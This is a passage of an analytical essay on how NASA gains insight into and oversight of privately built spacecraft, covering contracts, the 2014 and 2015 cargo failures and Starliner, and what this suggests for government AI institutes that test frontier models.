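# Insight and Oversight: NASA's Certification of Commercial Spacecraft and What It Offers State AI Institutes

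## Commercial spaceflight and state AI institutes: the background

NASA buys flights to orbit on spacecraft that private companies design, own and operate. This raises the question of how a government can vouch for a machine it did not design and does not own. Before a company's spacecraft can begin regular flights with astronauts, NASA must certify it by formally finding that the system meets stated requirements for a stated use. To do this, NASA relies on insight (deep knowledge of the company's design, tests and problems). It has much less oversight (authority to approve, reject or direct the work) than it had over its own spacecraft.

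Governments now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States have each set up an institute to test the most capable AI models, which private firms build and own.

### How NASA used to buy spacecraft

For half a century the question hardly arose, because NASA owned the design. According to a fact sheet on the Commercial Crew Program (NASA, 2015), the agency wrote the requirements and hired an aerospace contractor to build to its standards. NASA engineers oversaw every aspect of development, and the agency owned the finished spacecraft and the infrastructure for operating it. NASA developed Mercury, Gemini, Apollo, the Space Shuttle and the American section of the International Space Station this way.

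*NASA's "Commercial" Programs* (McAlister, 2021), a presentation from NASA headquarters, describes a commercial approach in which NASA defines "what" and industry defines "how". McAlister reports that NASA controlled and verified between 10,000 and 12,000 requirements for the Shuttle. It controls about 550 for the commercial crew vehicles and about 250 for the cargo vehicles, and the cargo requirements cover only how the vehicle interacts with the station. The thousands of lower-level requirements still exist, but the company controls them and NASA observes.

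Cost was one reason for the change. McAlister lists ten cancelled projects, among them the X-33 spaceplane and Constellation, the program of new rockets and capsules meant to follow the Shuttle. An expert panel had found Constellation "unsustainable" by 2010. Early signs were that commercial cargo craft would cost between a tenth and a quarter as much as similar vehicles bought the old way. That range is wide and comes from an official arguing for the approach, but NASA believed it enough to extend the method to carrying astronauts before the cargo program had launched anything.

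The other reason was the deadline set by the Shuttle's retirement. In 2004 President George W. Bush told NASA to look for commercial ways to supply the station once the Shuttle retired. The last Shuttle flew in July 2011, and from then on American astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of the Commercial Crew Program* (2013), an audit by the agency's inspector general, put the cost at $1.7 billion for 30 seats between 2012 and 2017, at prices from $47 million to more than $70 million each. The price later rose as high as $90 million, according to NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*.

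### From cargo to crew

In 2005 Michael Griffin, the new head of NASA, set aside $500 million over five years for companies willing to develop cargo spacecraft. Hackler (2014), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's history of the program, explains that this was far too little to pay for even one vehicle. The companies had to raise the rest themselves, so that they too had money at stake. NASA would help them develop a service and then buy deliveries, much as a traveler buys an airline ticket rather than an airplane.

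NASA picked two companies in August 2006, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money, and NASA ended the arrangement in October 2007. Orbital Sciences took its place a few months later, with about $170 million from NASA toward its development costs. SpaceX's Dragon reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013. NASA had already signed delivery contracts with both companies in 2008.

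Crew development followed the same path with more steps and more money. The award figures below come from NASA and the two publications by its inspector general.

| Year | Program | Legal form | Companies and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | Cargo development | Space Act Agreements | SpaceX, Rocketplane Kistler, then Orbital; $500 million budget |
| 2008 | Cargo delivery | Contracts | SpaceX and Orbital; 20 missions between them |
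| 2010 | Crew development, round 1 | Space Act Agreements | Five companies; $49.8 million |
| 2011 | Crew development, round 2 | Space Act Agreements | Four funded companies; $315.5 million |
| 2012 | Integrated crew designs | Space Act Agreements | Boeing $480 million, SpaceX $460 million, Sierra Nevada $227.5 million |
| 2012 | Certification plans | Contracts | The same three; about $10 million each |
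| 2014 | Crew vehicles, certification and first missions | Fixed-price contracts | Boeing $4.2 billion, SpaceX $2.6 billion |
| 2016 | Cargo delivery, second round | Contracts | SpaceX, Orbital ATK, Sierra Nevada; up to $14 billion |

### Agreements and contracts

Space Act Agreements are named after the 1958 law that founded NASA, which allowed the agency to enter into "other transactions" besides ordinary contracts. Under a funded agreement, NASA pays a company for reaching negotiated milestones, but legally it is not buying anything for itself. Most of the other terms follow from this. Because the company is not working for the government, NASA has no automatic claim on its inventions or data and cannot dictate the design. NASA also could not easily end the cargo agreements. Hackler lists the permitted grounds as mutual consent, a company's failure to perform, and events beyond NASA's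 control, such as war or a refusal by Congress to provide the money.

A procurement contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchases. Because NASA is buying something under such a contract, it can specify what the product must do and require proof that it does. These contracts often also let the government cancel for its own convenience.

For cargo, NASA could accept the weaker instrument partly because it controlled access to the station, even though it had no say over how a company built its spacecraft. A company could demonstrate its vehicle elsewhere in orbit, but to visit the station it had to meet the station's rules for approach and docking, which NASA staff condensed from many volumes to about 130 pages. Most bidders chose the station anyway because they hoped to win delivery contracts later.

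GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2011), a review by Congress's audit office, records that NASA studied its legal options and concluded that it could not use a Space Act Agreement to impose its safety requirements for flights with astronauts aboard. It planned to switch to contracts for the next phase of crew design. Then Congress provided $397 million of the $850 million that NASA had requested for 2012, and the agency went back to Space Act Agreements.

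Three companies carried their designs well past the preliminary stage under agreements that did not formally require them to meet NASA's safety requirements. At the same time, small certification contracts paid the same companies to explain how they would meet those requirements. A company that wanted the big 2014 contract was unlikely to ignore the requirements in practice. But NASA OIG warned at the time that the agreements made it harder to be sure the finished vehicles would comply. The warning seems fair, because a problem that NASA could only comment on in 2012 might be built into the hardware by the time NASA could require a fix.

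### What a fixed price does

NASA traditionally paid its contractors on a "cost-plus" basis, meaning the full cost of the work plus an amount for profit. If the work ran late, the government paid for the delay. Advocates of commercial contracting argued that this rewarded companies for doing more work, less efficiently. The arrangement also gave NASA a strong reason to supervise contractors closely, because it paid for their mistakes.

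Under a fixed-price contract, the company absorbs any cost overrun. Griffin compared the cargo program's milestone payments to those for a custom-built house, where the builder gets some money when the foundation is done, more when the frame and roof go up, and the rest when the house is complete. A company paid this way gains from any savings, including those it makes by convincing itself that a test is unnecessary. McAlister lists the fear that private firms would "cut corners" among the common criticisms of the approach.

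As the buyer, NASA gets a predictable bill but gives up what GAO called "some control over requirements and cost data". If NASA wants something extra partway through, it is asking for a different product from the one it bought, and the company can ask for more money. That is why GAO approved of NASA's plan to settle its main requirements before awarding contracts. The company also bears the expense of slow answers from the government. In July 2013, more than 65 percent of the companies' requests to use alternative standards or depart from a requirement had been waiting longer than NASA's goal of 90 days.

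A company can only set a sensible price for work it more or less knows how to do. McAlister therefore recommends the commercial approach when the job needs no technological breakthrough, the industry is already strong, the government will be a steady customer, and other customers are likely. McAlister would keep the traditional approach for a one-of-a-kind project that depends on inventing new technology.

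The price of fixed-price work can also rise when the buyer badly needs the product. In 2019 NASA's inspector general questioned $187 million in payments to Boeing, which NASA had intended to speed up the work and reduce the company's delays. The two crew contracts, worth $6.8 billion in 2014, now exceed $8 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of its June 2026 audit. That increase is a poor measure of overruns because NASA has bought more flights since 2014. Competition was supposed to limit the pressure to pay more, since NASA could let one company wait if it had two working vehicles.

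### The two vehicles at the end of 2026

NASA has only one certified commercial spacecraft for carrying crews, SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which was certified in 2020 and has regularly flown crews to the International Space Station since. The latest mission, Crew-13, lifted off on October 1, 2026, as Low (2026) reported for NASA in *NASA's SpaceX Crew-13 Launches to International Space Station*.

NASA has still not certified Boeing's Starliner. The capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024, on a test flight that suffered thruster failures and helium leaks. NASA later placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap. Starliner returned to Earth without a crew, and its two astronauts, who had expected to be away for about ten days, came back on a Crew Dragon after 286 days.

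Starliner's next flight will carry cargo but no crew. On September 28, NASA said it could launch in December or January (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). A month later, the date was January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). The flight is meant to test changes that keep the thrusters cooler. Boeing will still have to redesign the thruster valves before the next crewed flight, which NASA hopes will happen in mid-2028. That leaves Starliner perhaps two years of service before the International Space Station's planned retirement in 2030. NASA is continuing with Starliner partly because SpaceX intends to retire Dragon, and the agency wants an American vehicle to serve the private stations it expects to follow.

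### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called developers. They train a model on large amounts of text and other data, after which it can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model performs well. Because engineers do not write the model's behavior line by line, the developer has to test the model to learn much of how it behaves.

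State AI institutes are government bodies that do some of this testing themselves. They look mainly for dangers to the public and to national security, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a user can get around the developer's safeguards. Britain's began as a government taskforce in 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the country hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on crime and national security. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

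Both institutes depend largely on access that developers agree to give them, so their position is closer to NASA's under a Space Act Agreement than under the 2014 contracts. Even under the agreements, though, NASA paid for the milestones, and the companies knew that it might soon buy the flights.

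## What insight and oversight mean

While NASA relied on Space Act Agreements, it could learn a great deal about designs it had no power to change. NASA calls this knowledge "insight" and the power to change a design "oversight". Its staff have used both words for years without quite agreeing on what they mean, and some of the differences in definition affect who can stop a bad design.

### NASA's competing definitions

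The most official definitions come from a 2006 NASA policy directive on launch vehicles. The NASA Office of Inspector General's 2011 audit, *NASA's Challenges Certifying and Acquiring Commercial Crew Transportation Services*, applies them to commercial crew. Insight means understanding what a contractor is doing by monitoring selected measures and milestones. NASA staff get it by reading documents, attending meetings and tests, and checking compliance. Oversight combines insight with approval, which NASA gives by authorizing the contractor in writing to proceed or by formally accepting a plan or a test. The directive's term for this combination is "technical oversight".

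Wayne Hale, a former Shuttle program manager, and Frank Bauer, a NASA engineer, worked on the same question for commercial crew. They described insight as the ability to "penetrate" the processes of a provider, the company that designs, owns and operates the spacecraft. That sounds like much more than monitoring selected milestones. They used oversight to mean watchful care, with some power to approve and direct.

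The clearest distinction between insight and oversight is in *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* (Kennedy, 2018), which draws on work in the Shuttle, space station and commercial crew programs. The paper defines insight as a clear understanding of the provider's activities and problems, without authority or responsibility to direct the work, and oversight as responsibility for the work and authority to direct and manage it.

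These definitions differ on whether the power to approve counts as oversight. Suppose an official can reject a test report but cannot tell the company to run a different test. That official has oversight under the launch directive but not under Kennedy's wording, which mentions only directing and managing. Kennedy probably did not mean to leave approval out, since the same paper describes oversight and approval as one role.

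The definitions also differ on whether someone can have oversight while knowing very little. Kennedy's definition allows it, but the directive's does not, because it makes insight part of oversight. Only Kennedy's definition includes responsibility, so whoever directs the work must also answer for it.

NASA's software engineering handbook also treats insight as a continuum, from reading a supplier's quarterly reports to witnessing its tests. Someone who reports that NASA "had insight" into a spacecraft may therefore mean almost any level of involvement in that range.

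People still use the two terms loosely. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, discussing what had gone wrong with Starliner's crewed test flight, complained that NASA had lacked the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently and had applied "insight versus oversight" inconsistently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. Part of the remedy is to rebuild NASA's engineering skills by turning contractor jobs back into civil service posts. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, Isaacman described this as a move from insight toward more hands-on oversight. By any of the definitions above, though, hiring engineers mainly increases insight, and it increases oversight only if NASA also gives them something to approve or direct.

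### Six separate rights

Much of the confusion goes away if "insight" and "oversight" are replaced with a list of what a government has the right to do about a private design. There are six such rights, and a government can hold some without the others.

| Right | What it lets the government do | Insight or oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| To see | Read documents, attend tests, look over the vehicle | Insight |
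| To comment | Tell the provider what looks wrong | Insight, though comments can carry weight |
| To require an answer | Make the provider respond in writing, with reasons | Disputed |
| To approve | Accept or reject a plan, a test or a piece of evidence | Oversight in the launch directive; less clear in Kennedy's definition |
| To direct | Order a particular change or test | Oversight |
| To refuse use | Decline to fly on the vehicle | Oversight when it is a launch decision; otherwise any customer's right |

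Insight covers more than drawings. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists failure analysis among the things NASA might monitor without approving. In that case, the company decides why a part broke and whether its repair is good enough. NASA's involvement can still vary, and Kennedy asks whether its experts will take part in an investigation or only read the provider's summary afterward.

At the design reviews for commercial crew, according to Kennedy, NASA could only submit comments for the provider's consideration. The provider could ignore them, but it had reason to take them seriously because they came from the customer it most wanted to please. The Inspector General worried that if NASA told the companies in its development program where their designs fell short of its requirements, companies outside the program might call that an unfair advantage. They could then formally challenge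 the next contract award and delay it.

The right to require an answer is the hardest to classify as insight or oversight. Kennedy wants the two sides to settle early whether NASA's concerns are suggestions or formal issues that need a written technical response, with reasons and a plan for any remaining work. The provider still makes the decision, so this right could count as a thorough form of insight. But responding takes up the provider's time and puts its reasoning on record, and NASA can hold the company to it later. Kennedy reports that some companies answered NASA's requests for information by saying the government did not need the data. NASA's engineers had to endorse the vehicle for flight, and they saw such requests as part of understanding what they were endorsing.

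On paper, the power to approve work lets an official stop it but not direct it. Yet an official who rejects every kind of valve except one has in effect chosen the valve. How much an official can direct work this way depends on the permitted grounds for rejection. The company keeps most of its freedom if the official may only judge whether the evidence meets a written requirement, but if the official may reject anything that seems unwise, approval becomes hard to distinguish from direction.

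Refusing use can also mean either deciding not to launch a vehicle or declining to buy it. The Inspector General counts the decision whether to launch as an example of oversight, but declining to buy a vehicle would not normally be called oversight.

### Inspection, audit and certification

An inspection is a check on the condition of a particular thing, such as a weld or a finished capsule. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists vehicle inspections as one method of insight. If the inspector can reject the weld, the same inspection also serves as oversight.

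An audit checks whether an organization follows its own procedures, often by sampling its records, and can leave the product itself largely unexamined. Kennedy compares how NASA engineers prepared for flights in three programs, and separates tasks where they reviewed the work and concurred from tasks where they only audited or kept watch. For commercial crew, the engineers checked during the design phase that the provider had a proper process for producing the packages of records that accompany finished hardware, and that it was using that process. They did not go through the individual packages when they endorsed a flight.

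Certification involves both roles. NASA learns about the spacecraft through insight and exercises oversight when it decides whether to certify. Kennedy distinguishes two kinds of certification. Design certification establishes that the design meets its requirements. Certification of flight readiness comes later and concerns one vehicle on one mission, including anything that has changed or gone wrong since the last flight, because a capsule with a certified design can still be unfit to fly.

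Readers cannot tell from a certificate alone how much its signers knew. Kennedy asks whether NASA's engineers are endorsing a vehicle based on deep knowledge of it, on whatever the company sent them, or on material the company made available "for possible review".

### Three invented cases

A NASA engineer might have a desk in the provider's factory and access to every drawing and test result. If the engineer notices that a valve sticks when it gets hot and writes a comment, the chief designer can read it, disagree and move on. This is insight by everyone's definition, since the engineer can only see and comment. The comment matters more if a NASA official must later approve the evidence for that valve, because it is then an early warning of a rejection and gives the designer a reason to reconsider. Without that approval step, the company can ignore the comment with no immediate consequences.

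Now suppose the official who must approve the evidence receives only a two-page summary, because the subcontractor that made the valve will not release its test data. Under the launch directive, this falls short of oversight because the official lacks insight, though most people would call it oversight because nothing proceeds without the official's signature. The official can refuse to sign until the data arrive, but this gets harder as the launch date approaches. Kennedy describes NASA's insight into commercial crew subcontractors as limited and lists missing subcontractor data among the usual difficulties. For its launch services, NASA requires contracts to give it insight into subcontractors too.

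In the last case, a buyer is offered a finished vehicle and can only accept or decline it. This buyer has neither insight nor oversight, but may have influence. NASA had some influence over the companies working under Space Act Agreements because they hoped to sell it flights later. The buyer's influence depends on what else it could buy. NASA's alternative was the increasingly expensive Soyuz, and a buyer in that position will be reluctant to decline.

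### The model of 2011

NASA's plan for commercial crew assigned insight and oversight to different people, much as Hale and Bauer had recommended. As GAO described it in December 2011, a Partner Integration Team of specialists from across NASA would work alongside each company's engineers, with some members based at or near the company's site. The team would help solve technical problems and call in more NASA experts where necessary, but it would not have to approve anything.

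The manager of the Commercial Crew Program had the authority to approve and chaired a Program Control Board. The board could approve milestones, alter the criteria for reaching them and change NASA's requirements. A separate Technical Review Board would examine proposed changes to the requirements and run the safety reviews. The embedded team told these boards what it had learned, and the boards made the decisions.

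The NASA Office of Inspector General had described an earlier version of the idea, in which a core team would follow one company's vehicle throughout its life. NASA might add specialists for major reviews, or for riskier parts of the design such as the system that pulls a capsule away from a failing rocket. The team might also independently analyze where the design departed from NASA's requirements. In May 2011, NASA wrote that a core team of experts would "closely follow the development of the vehicles".

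Under this plan, NASA would learn about the company's work continuously but make decisions only at set points. On its traditional programs, NASA's engineers took part in decisions throughout, so they had many chances to correct mistakes, but the contractor often had to wait for them. With set decision points, a company knows in advance when it needs NASA's agreement and can keep working in between. It is also clearer who made each decision. An engineer who gives advice does not end up making the design decisions, at least if the company feels free to reject the advice.

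The drawback is the time between decisions. If the embedded team finds a bad valve soon after one milestone, it can only advise until the next, and by then the company may have built the valve into a lot of hardware. Rejecting it is then more expensive for everybody. Kennedy describes "launch fever", the growing temptation to accept risks as a flight approaches. A part that engineers would have routinely replaced a few months earlier now prompts an argument about whether replacing it is worth delaying the launch.

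GAO pointed out that milestone approvals under the plan would depend on sufficient insight from the teams, and that both the companies and NASA's team members would have to be willing to report when work was going badly. Reporting problems may be awkward for an engineer who has spent a year helping a company solve them. NASA had begun using parts of the model in the second round of crew development, but GAO thought it was too early to judge whether the model worked.

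### Counting the people

Hale and Bauer also tried to measure government involvement. In slides from March 2010, they compared programs by the number of contractor employees per civil servant. The figures below come from the version that the NASA Office of Inspector General published.

| Kind of program | Contractor employees per civil servant | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and commercial spacecraft built under contract | 10 to 250 | Genesis, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, GPS III |
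| Commercial cargo | 20 to 80 | Falcon and Dragon, Taurus II |
| Launch services | 17 | Delta II, Atlas V |
| Traditional human spaceflight | 4 to 10 | Space Shuttle |

A project with 1,000 contractor employees would have between 13 and 50 civil servants at the ratios for cargo, about 59 at the ratio for launch services, and between 100 and 250 at the ratios for traditional human spaceflight. The published chart shows these precedents but has no entry for commercial crew, because NASA had not finished working out its model when the Inspector General wrote.

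The ratios roughly indicate how much effort the government puts into supervision, but they are a poor measure of its power over a company, because fifty people who read reports count the same as fifty who approve drawings. The count covers only civil servants, so it leaves out any outside engineers NASA hires to check a company's work. A lean company will also seem more closely supervised than a bloated one, because the same number of officials watch fewer employees. The range in the table's first row is wide enough to include all the cargo and launch services figures.

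### Can deep insight make up for less oversight?

The case for giving up approvals rests on the idea that good knowledge makes many of them unnecessary. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The government wants approval rights mainly so that it can catch dangerous mistakes that the provider has missed.
2. Engineers who work alongside the provider will find most of these mistakes, and find them while they are still cheap to fix.
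3. A provider will usually fix a serious mistake once it has seen the evidence, because it wants more contracts and does not want to kill anyone.
4. Each additional approval costs time and money.
5. A few approvals at well-chosen points can deal with the cases where persuasion fails.

If this reasoning is right, a government with deep insight can drop most of its approvals without accepting much more danger. NASA's auditors supported parts of it. The NASA Office of Inspector General wanted enough insight and oversight to establish that a vehicle was safe, without driving up costs unnecessarily. GAO stressed that when the government gives up control of the detailed requirements for something as risky as carrying astronauts, it needs strong involvement of other kinds to understand the critical technologies in the company's design.

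One objection to the third premise, which has some merit, is that knowledge without authority changes nothing. The engineer who found the sticking valve was right, but the valve stayed in place. A fixed price gives even an honest company a reason to resist expensive repairs. Kennedy observes that cost and schedule pressure can shape what people consider "safe enough". As a safeguard, Kennedy prefers a "healthy tension" between engineers who are free of those pressures and colleagues who are not, but this works only if both groups have the ability and the authority to influence the design.

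The objection holds against insight on its own, but the 2011 model also had a program manager who could withhold approval.

 

That makes the argument depend mostly on the fifth premise. The embedded engineers' knowledge has to reach the program manager in time to act on it, and the manager has to be willing to do so.

Full authority over a spacecraft does not guarantee that decision-makers get the safety information they need. NASA owned the Space Shuttle and could order any change to it. Yet after Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, a presidential commission found that project managers had not given full and timely safety information to the program's leaders, who had the authority to stop the launch.

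Launch failures in the late 1990s also offer evidence of what can happen when a government steps back. Kennedy recounts that five of 25 American launches failed within ten months, three of them Titan IVs and two Delta IIIs. The failures followed sharp cuts in the government's technical involvement, a change in how it bought launches and the approaching retirement of some of the rockets. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much the loss of government engineers mattered. It is also impossible to separate the effects of losing insight from those of losing oversight, since the government had cut back on both. The official review recommended clear authority, as well as a clear view of design changes and independent checks on the contractor's work.

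The argument for lighter oversight depends on the government getting deep insight in its place. If Isaacman's account of Starliner is right, NASA accepted lighter oversight without getting enough insight.

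## What NASA was allowed to see in cargo and crew programs

NASA asked for less information about cargo spacecraft than about crew spacecraft. Its few requirements for cargo vehicles covered only their behavior around the space station.

The companies controlled the lower-level requirements, which in McAlister's scheme cover the spacecraft and the rocket separately, along with their subsystems, components and suppliers. NASA lost two cargo missions, in 2014 and 2015, to failures at those levels. A pump inside an engine caused one loss, and a strut inside a tank most likely caused the other.

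### Antares, October 2014

On October 28, 2014, Orbital's Antares rocket lifted off from Virginia with about 2.3 metric tons of supplies for the station. An engine exploded about 15 seconds later, and the rocket fell back beside its launch pad. The accident injured no one.

Orbital led the investigation of the Orb-3 failure. The launch had a commercial license, and federal rules put the company, not its customer, in charge of investigating such accidents, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Unable To Determine Root Cause of Last Year's Orb-3 Failure* (2015). Orbital invited representatives of the station program to join its investigation board. NASA also set up its own review team, which had to look for the cause independently and check Orbital's work.

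The summary of that review, NASA's *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report* (2015), places the explosion in a pump that fed liquid oxygen to one of the two main engines. A rotating part rubbed against a stationary one, and the friction started a fire. Soviet engineers built the core of the engine in the early 1970s for their moon rocket. The American firm Aerojet Rocketdyne later adapted it, and Antares ran it at higher power than its designers had planned.

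Orbital's investigators agreed with NASA about the immediate cause. NASA's team could not establish why the parts had touched, and kept three explanations open: a pump design that was hard to run reliably, debris in the pump, and a machining defect. The evidence for the defect was mixed. A similar one turned up in another engine that had failed a ground test that May, but the team also found one in an engine that had been through extensive ground testing in 1998, although wear might have caused that one. Orbital had not published its own report when NASA's summary came out, so outsiders could not tell whether Orbital and NASA disagreed about the underlying cause.

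The team also asked how well NASA had understood the risk beforehand. It found that neither Orbital nor Aerojet Rocketdyne knew enough about the old engine's design or its history of failures. The companies could not have told NASA what they did not know, though closer contact might have shown NASA how much they were missing. The station program assessed the risk of each rocket, but the team warned that these assessments "may provide a false sense of security". The rocket's design kept changing, and the NASA manager responsible for following it had neither a development phase nor funding to study the changes.

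The reviewers thought a thorough test program for the engine's new use would probably have exposed the problem. Knowing that Orbital had skipped such a program would not have let NASA order one, because Orbital was responsible for its own rocket. Even so, the reviewers concluded the cargo arrangement was generally working as intended. Station managers chose each flight's cargo based on the rocket's risk and how badly the station needed the items, and they believed NASA was saving a lot of money despite the losses.

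The team recommended that, in future programs, NASA sign fixed-price contracts to use a system only after companies finish developing and demonstrating it. NASA had signed Orbital's delivery contract in 2008, five years before Cygnus first reached the station.

### Falcon 9, June 2015

SpaceX lost a cargo mission eight months after Orbital did. Its Falcon 9 rocket broke apart on June 28, 2015, a little over two minutes into flight. SpaceX ran the investigation and invited NASA, the Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration to take part. NASA's representative joined the team but had no vote. In August, NASA also asked its Launch Services Program, the office that buys rockets for its satellites and science missions, to review the failure independently.

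The two investigations agreed on most of the sequence of events. A helium bottle broke loose inside the upper stage's liquid oxygen tank, shot upward and burst the tank. The bottle probably came free because a steel eye bolt at the end of its supporting strut snapped.

SpaceX thought a defect in the metal was the most probable reason the strut failed. Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure* (2018) quotes SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying the material was certified to handle 10,000 pounds of force but the strut failed at 2,000.

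NASA's reviewers put more of the responsibility on SpaceX. In NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018), they accept that a material defect was possible but consider manufacturing damage, faulty installation and the failure of another part of the strut equally credible. Their main technical finding was that SpaceX had made a design error by using an industrial-grade casting, instead of an aerospace-grade one, where it would be extremely cold and under heavy load. SpaceX had disregarded the manufacturer's recommended safety factor of four, which means that the part should be able to bear four times the load expected in use, and had not tested the part adequately for flight conditions.

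The disagreement affected what SpaceX needed to fix. If the metal was bad, the company could screen its struts or find another supplier, but if the design was wrong, it also had to reconsider how it chose ordinary commercial parts. NASA's reviewers had some evidence of a wider problem, because SpaceX had also ignored a manufacturer's caution about wire ropes elsewhere in the upper stage, although the ropes played no part in the accident.

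The published summary calls a design error a credible cause of the failure but leaves several others open, and nine of the 115 telemetry readings from the failure were still not fully explained. SpaceNews reported NASA's conclusion more firmly, as a design flaw "rather than a manufacturing defect".

NASA's reviewers could challenge SpaceX in this much detail because they had analyzed the flight data separately and had a test chamber built at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center to check a rival explanation. That explanation was a leak of liquid oxygen, which they ruled out. They also knew the rocket unusually well because their office had recently worked on certifying it for more valuable NASA payloads.

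One of those payloads, the ocean-monitoring satellite Jason-3, was due to fly on the same version of the Falcon 9. Its launch contract gave NASA the right to accept or reject SpaceX's findings and repairs. So although NASA had no vote in the investigation of the cargo flight, it could refuse to accept the results for the satellite's launch.

SpaceX and NASA dealt with every credible cause before Jason-3 launched successfully in January 2016. This is only modest evidence that NASA's right to approve was useful, because SpaceX had its own reasons to fix the rocket. The right also had limits, because SpaceX had already launched a newer version of the Falcon 9 in December 2015. NASA did not release its summary to the public until March 2018.

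### Could NASA comment on the early crew designs?

Some people who came to commercial crew from cargo or satellite work argued that a part was "good enough for cargo". Kennedy rejects this reasoning because losing a crew is much worse than losing cargo. NASA needed to know more about the crew vehicles, and to know it while the companies were still designing them. Yet until 2014 it paid for most of the design work through Space Act Agreements, and two accounts conflict on whether its engineers could give the companies any feedback.

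*The Evolution of the NASA Commercial Crew Program Mission Assurance Process*, a 2016 paper by Canfield, a NASA safety specialist, says that the agreements allowed NASA to provide feedback on each company's design. The investigators' report on Starliner's crewed test flight, which NASA released in 2026, says nearly the opposite. Under the agreements and related guidance, it says, NASA teams were "prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" and could not require a company to resolve the feedback they did submit. Zimmerman quotes the passage at length in *NASA on Starliner*, a blog post critical of the investigators' conclusions.

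Neither passage names a particular round of agreements, but Canfield's description best fits the rounds of 2010 and 2011. Canfield places the feedback in the period when NASA was still refining its requirements. According to GAO, NASA began work on those requirements in December 2009 and planned to have them ready by December 2011. Canfield adds that once the requirements were settled, NASA used contracts to give feedback on whether the designs complied. The first of these contracts were presumably the small certification contracts of late 2012.

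The "key design phases" were probably in the remaining round, the large design agreements of 2012, under which three companies developed complete vehicles. The companies were competing for the contract to build and fly their vehicles, and NASA's inspector general had already warned that advice from the agency might look like an unfair advantage. A complete ban is less likely in the 2011 round, because NASA had begun carrying out parts of its plan to send specialists to work with the companies on technical problems. The investigators also mention submitted feedback, which suggests that some of it got through.

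If this reading is right, the two accounts mostly cover different years. More importantly, both are consistent with a company being able to finish its design under an agreement without settling NASA's objections to it.

NASA had planned to avoid this danger by switching to contracts, because the next phase required it to work closely with the companies. In December 2011, days before NASA was due to invite bids, William Gerstenmaier, its head of human spaceflight, reversed the decision. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Changes Course on Commercial Crew* attributes the change to the budget. NASA had a shortfall for 2012 and faced uncertain funding in later years, and Gerstenmaier said fixed-price contracts would not work in those conditions.

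NASA also wanted to keep several companies competing, and in effect gave up some control over the designs to do so. GAO had warned that the smaller budget might leave NASA able to support only one company, which could then charge more, but Gerstenmaier still hoped to choose at least two. The industry's trade association was delighted and predicted that the agreements would save money and shorten NASA's dependence on Russia.

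SpacePolicyOnline warned that, under the agreements, a company might also misunderstand a NASA requirement and not discover the mistake until a formal contract began.

### The Government Insight clause

The 2014 contracts gave NASA firmer rights to information. As Canfield explains, the companies had to deliver only a limited set of documents for NASA's approval. To see the rest, NASA added a special Government Insight clause that let it check compliance by looking at the companies' own data. NASA also changed the standard inspection clause for services so it could inspect research and development work, though its staff would examine only selected items.

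Each company also had to write an Insight Implementation Plan setting out how NASA would get the access to data that the clause allowed. The plan covered practical matters such as which database NASA's engineers would use or which meetings they would attend.

It makes sense for the company to write this plan, because it knows where its records are and can avoid the expense of preparing a second set for the government. But this also lets the company decide how easy it will be to check its work. NASA probably had some protection against an obstructive plan, since Canfield treats it as one of the documents that the companies had to deliver and NASA had to approve.

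A right of access may be of little use if engineers cannot find what they need. Kennedy, who writes from experience of several NASA programs, reports that people with broad access to a company's files compared searching them to finding a needle in a haystack or "dumpster diving". Some links led to irrelevant or missing material. Engineers wasted time on out-of-date documents, and summaries left out details they needed for decisions about flights. Searching also cut into the time set aside for reading documents before a major review. A badly kept archive can cause these problems even if the company hides nothing.

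### Working beside the company's engineers

NASA's Partner Integration Teams, some of whose members worked at or near the companies' sites, could sometimes ask a person instead of searching for a document. They could learn why an engineer had chosen a part or which test result was causing concern, even if nobody had written it down yet. Kennedy recommends this kind of direct conversation, already in use on NASA's Orion spacecraft, to clear up misunderstandings before they turn into formal paperwork.

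The teams also reported to the NASA boards that decided whether a company had earned its next payment. A company might therefore speak less freely to the teams, so the arrangement required some trust.

Being on site did not settle what a specialist was entitled to see. In August 2018, seven years after GAO described the teams, NASA's administrator told staff that the agency expected its engineers to be embedded with the companies so that it would remain a "smart buyer". Later that year, Kennedy was still asking for rules on everyday contact, including whether engineers on both sides could talk whenever they liked and who could add dangers to the shared list of risks or remove them. Kennedy complains that people too often put off such decisions and waited to see how things would work out.

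The companies could decline NASA's comments at design reviews, so NASA came to rely on its later review of their hazard reports to force changes to designs it found unacceptable. By then, much of the design was finished.

### What remained out of sight

Kennedy's paper includes a 2017 comparison of what NASA's engineers examined before endorsing a flight. Orion is a useful contrast because NASA owns it and follows its construction much more closely.

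| Subject | Commercial crew | Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Hundreds, covering flight safety | Thousands |
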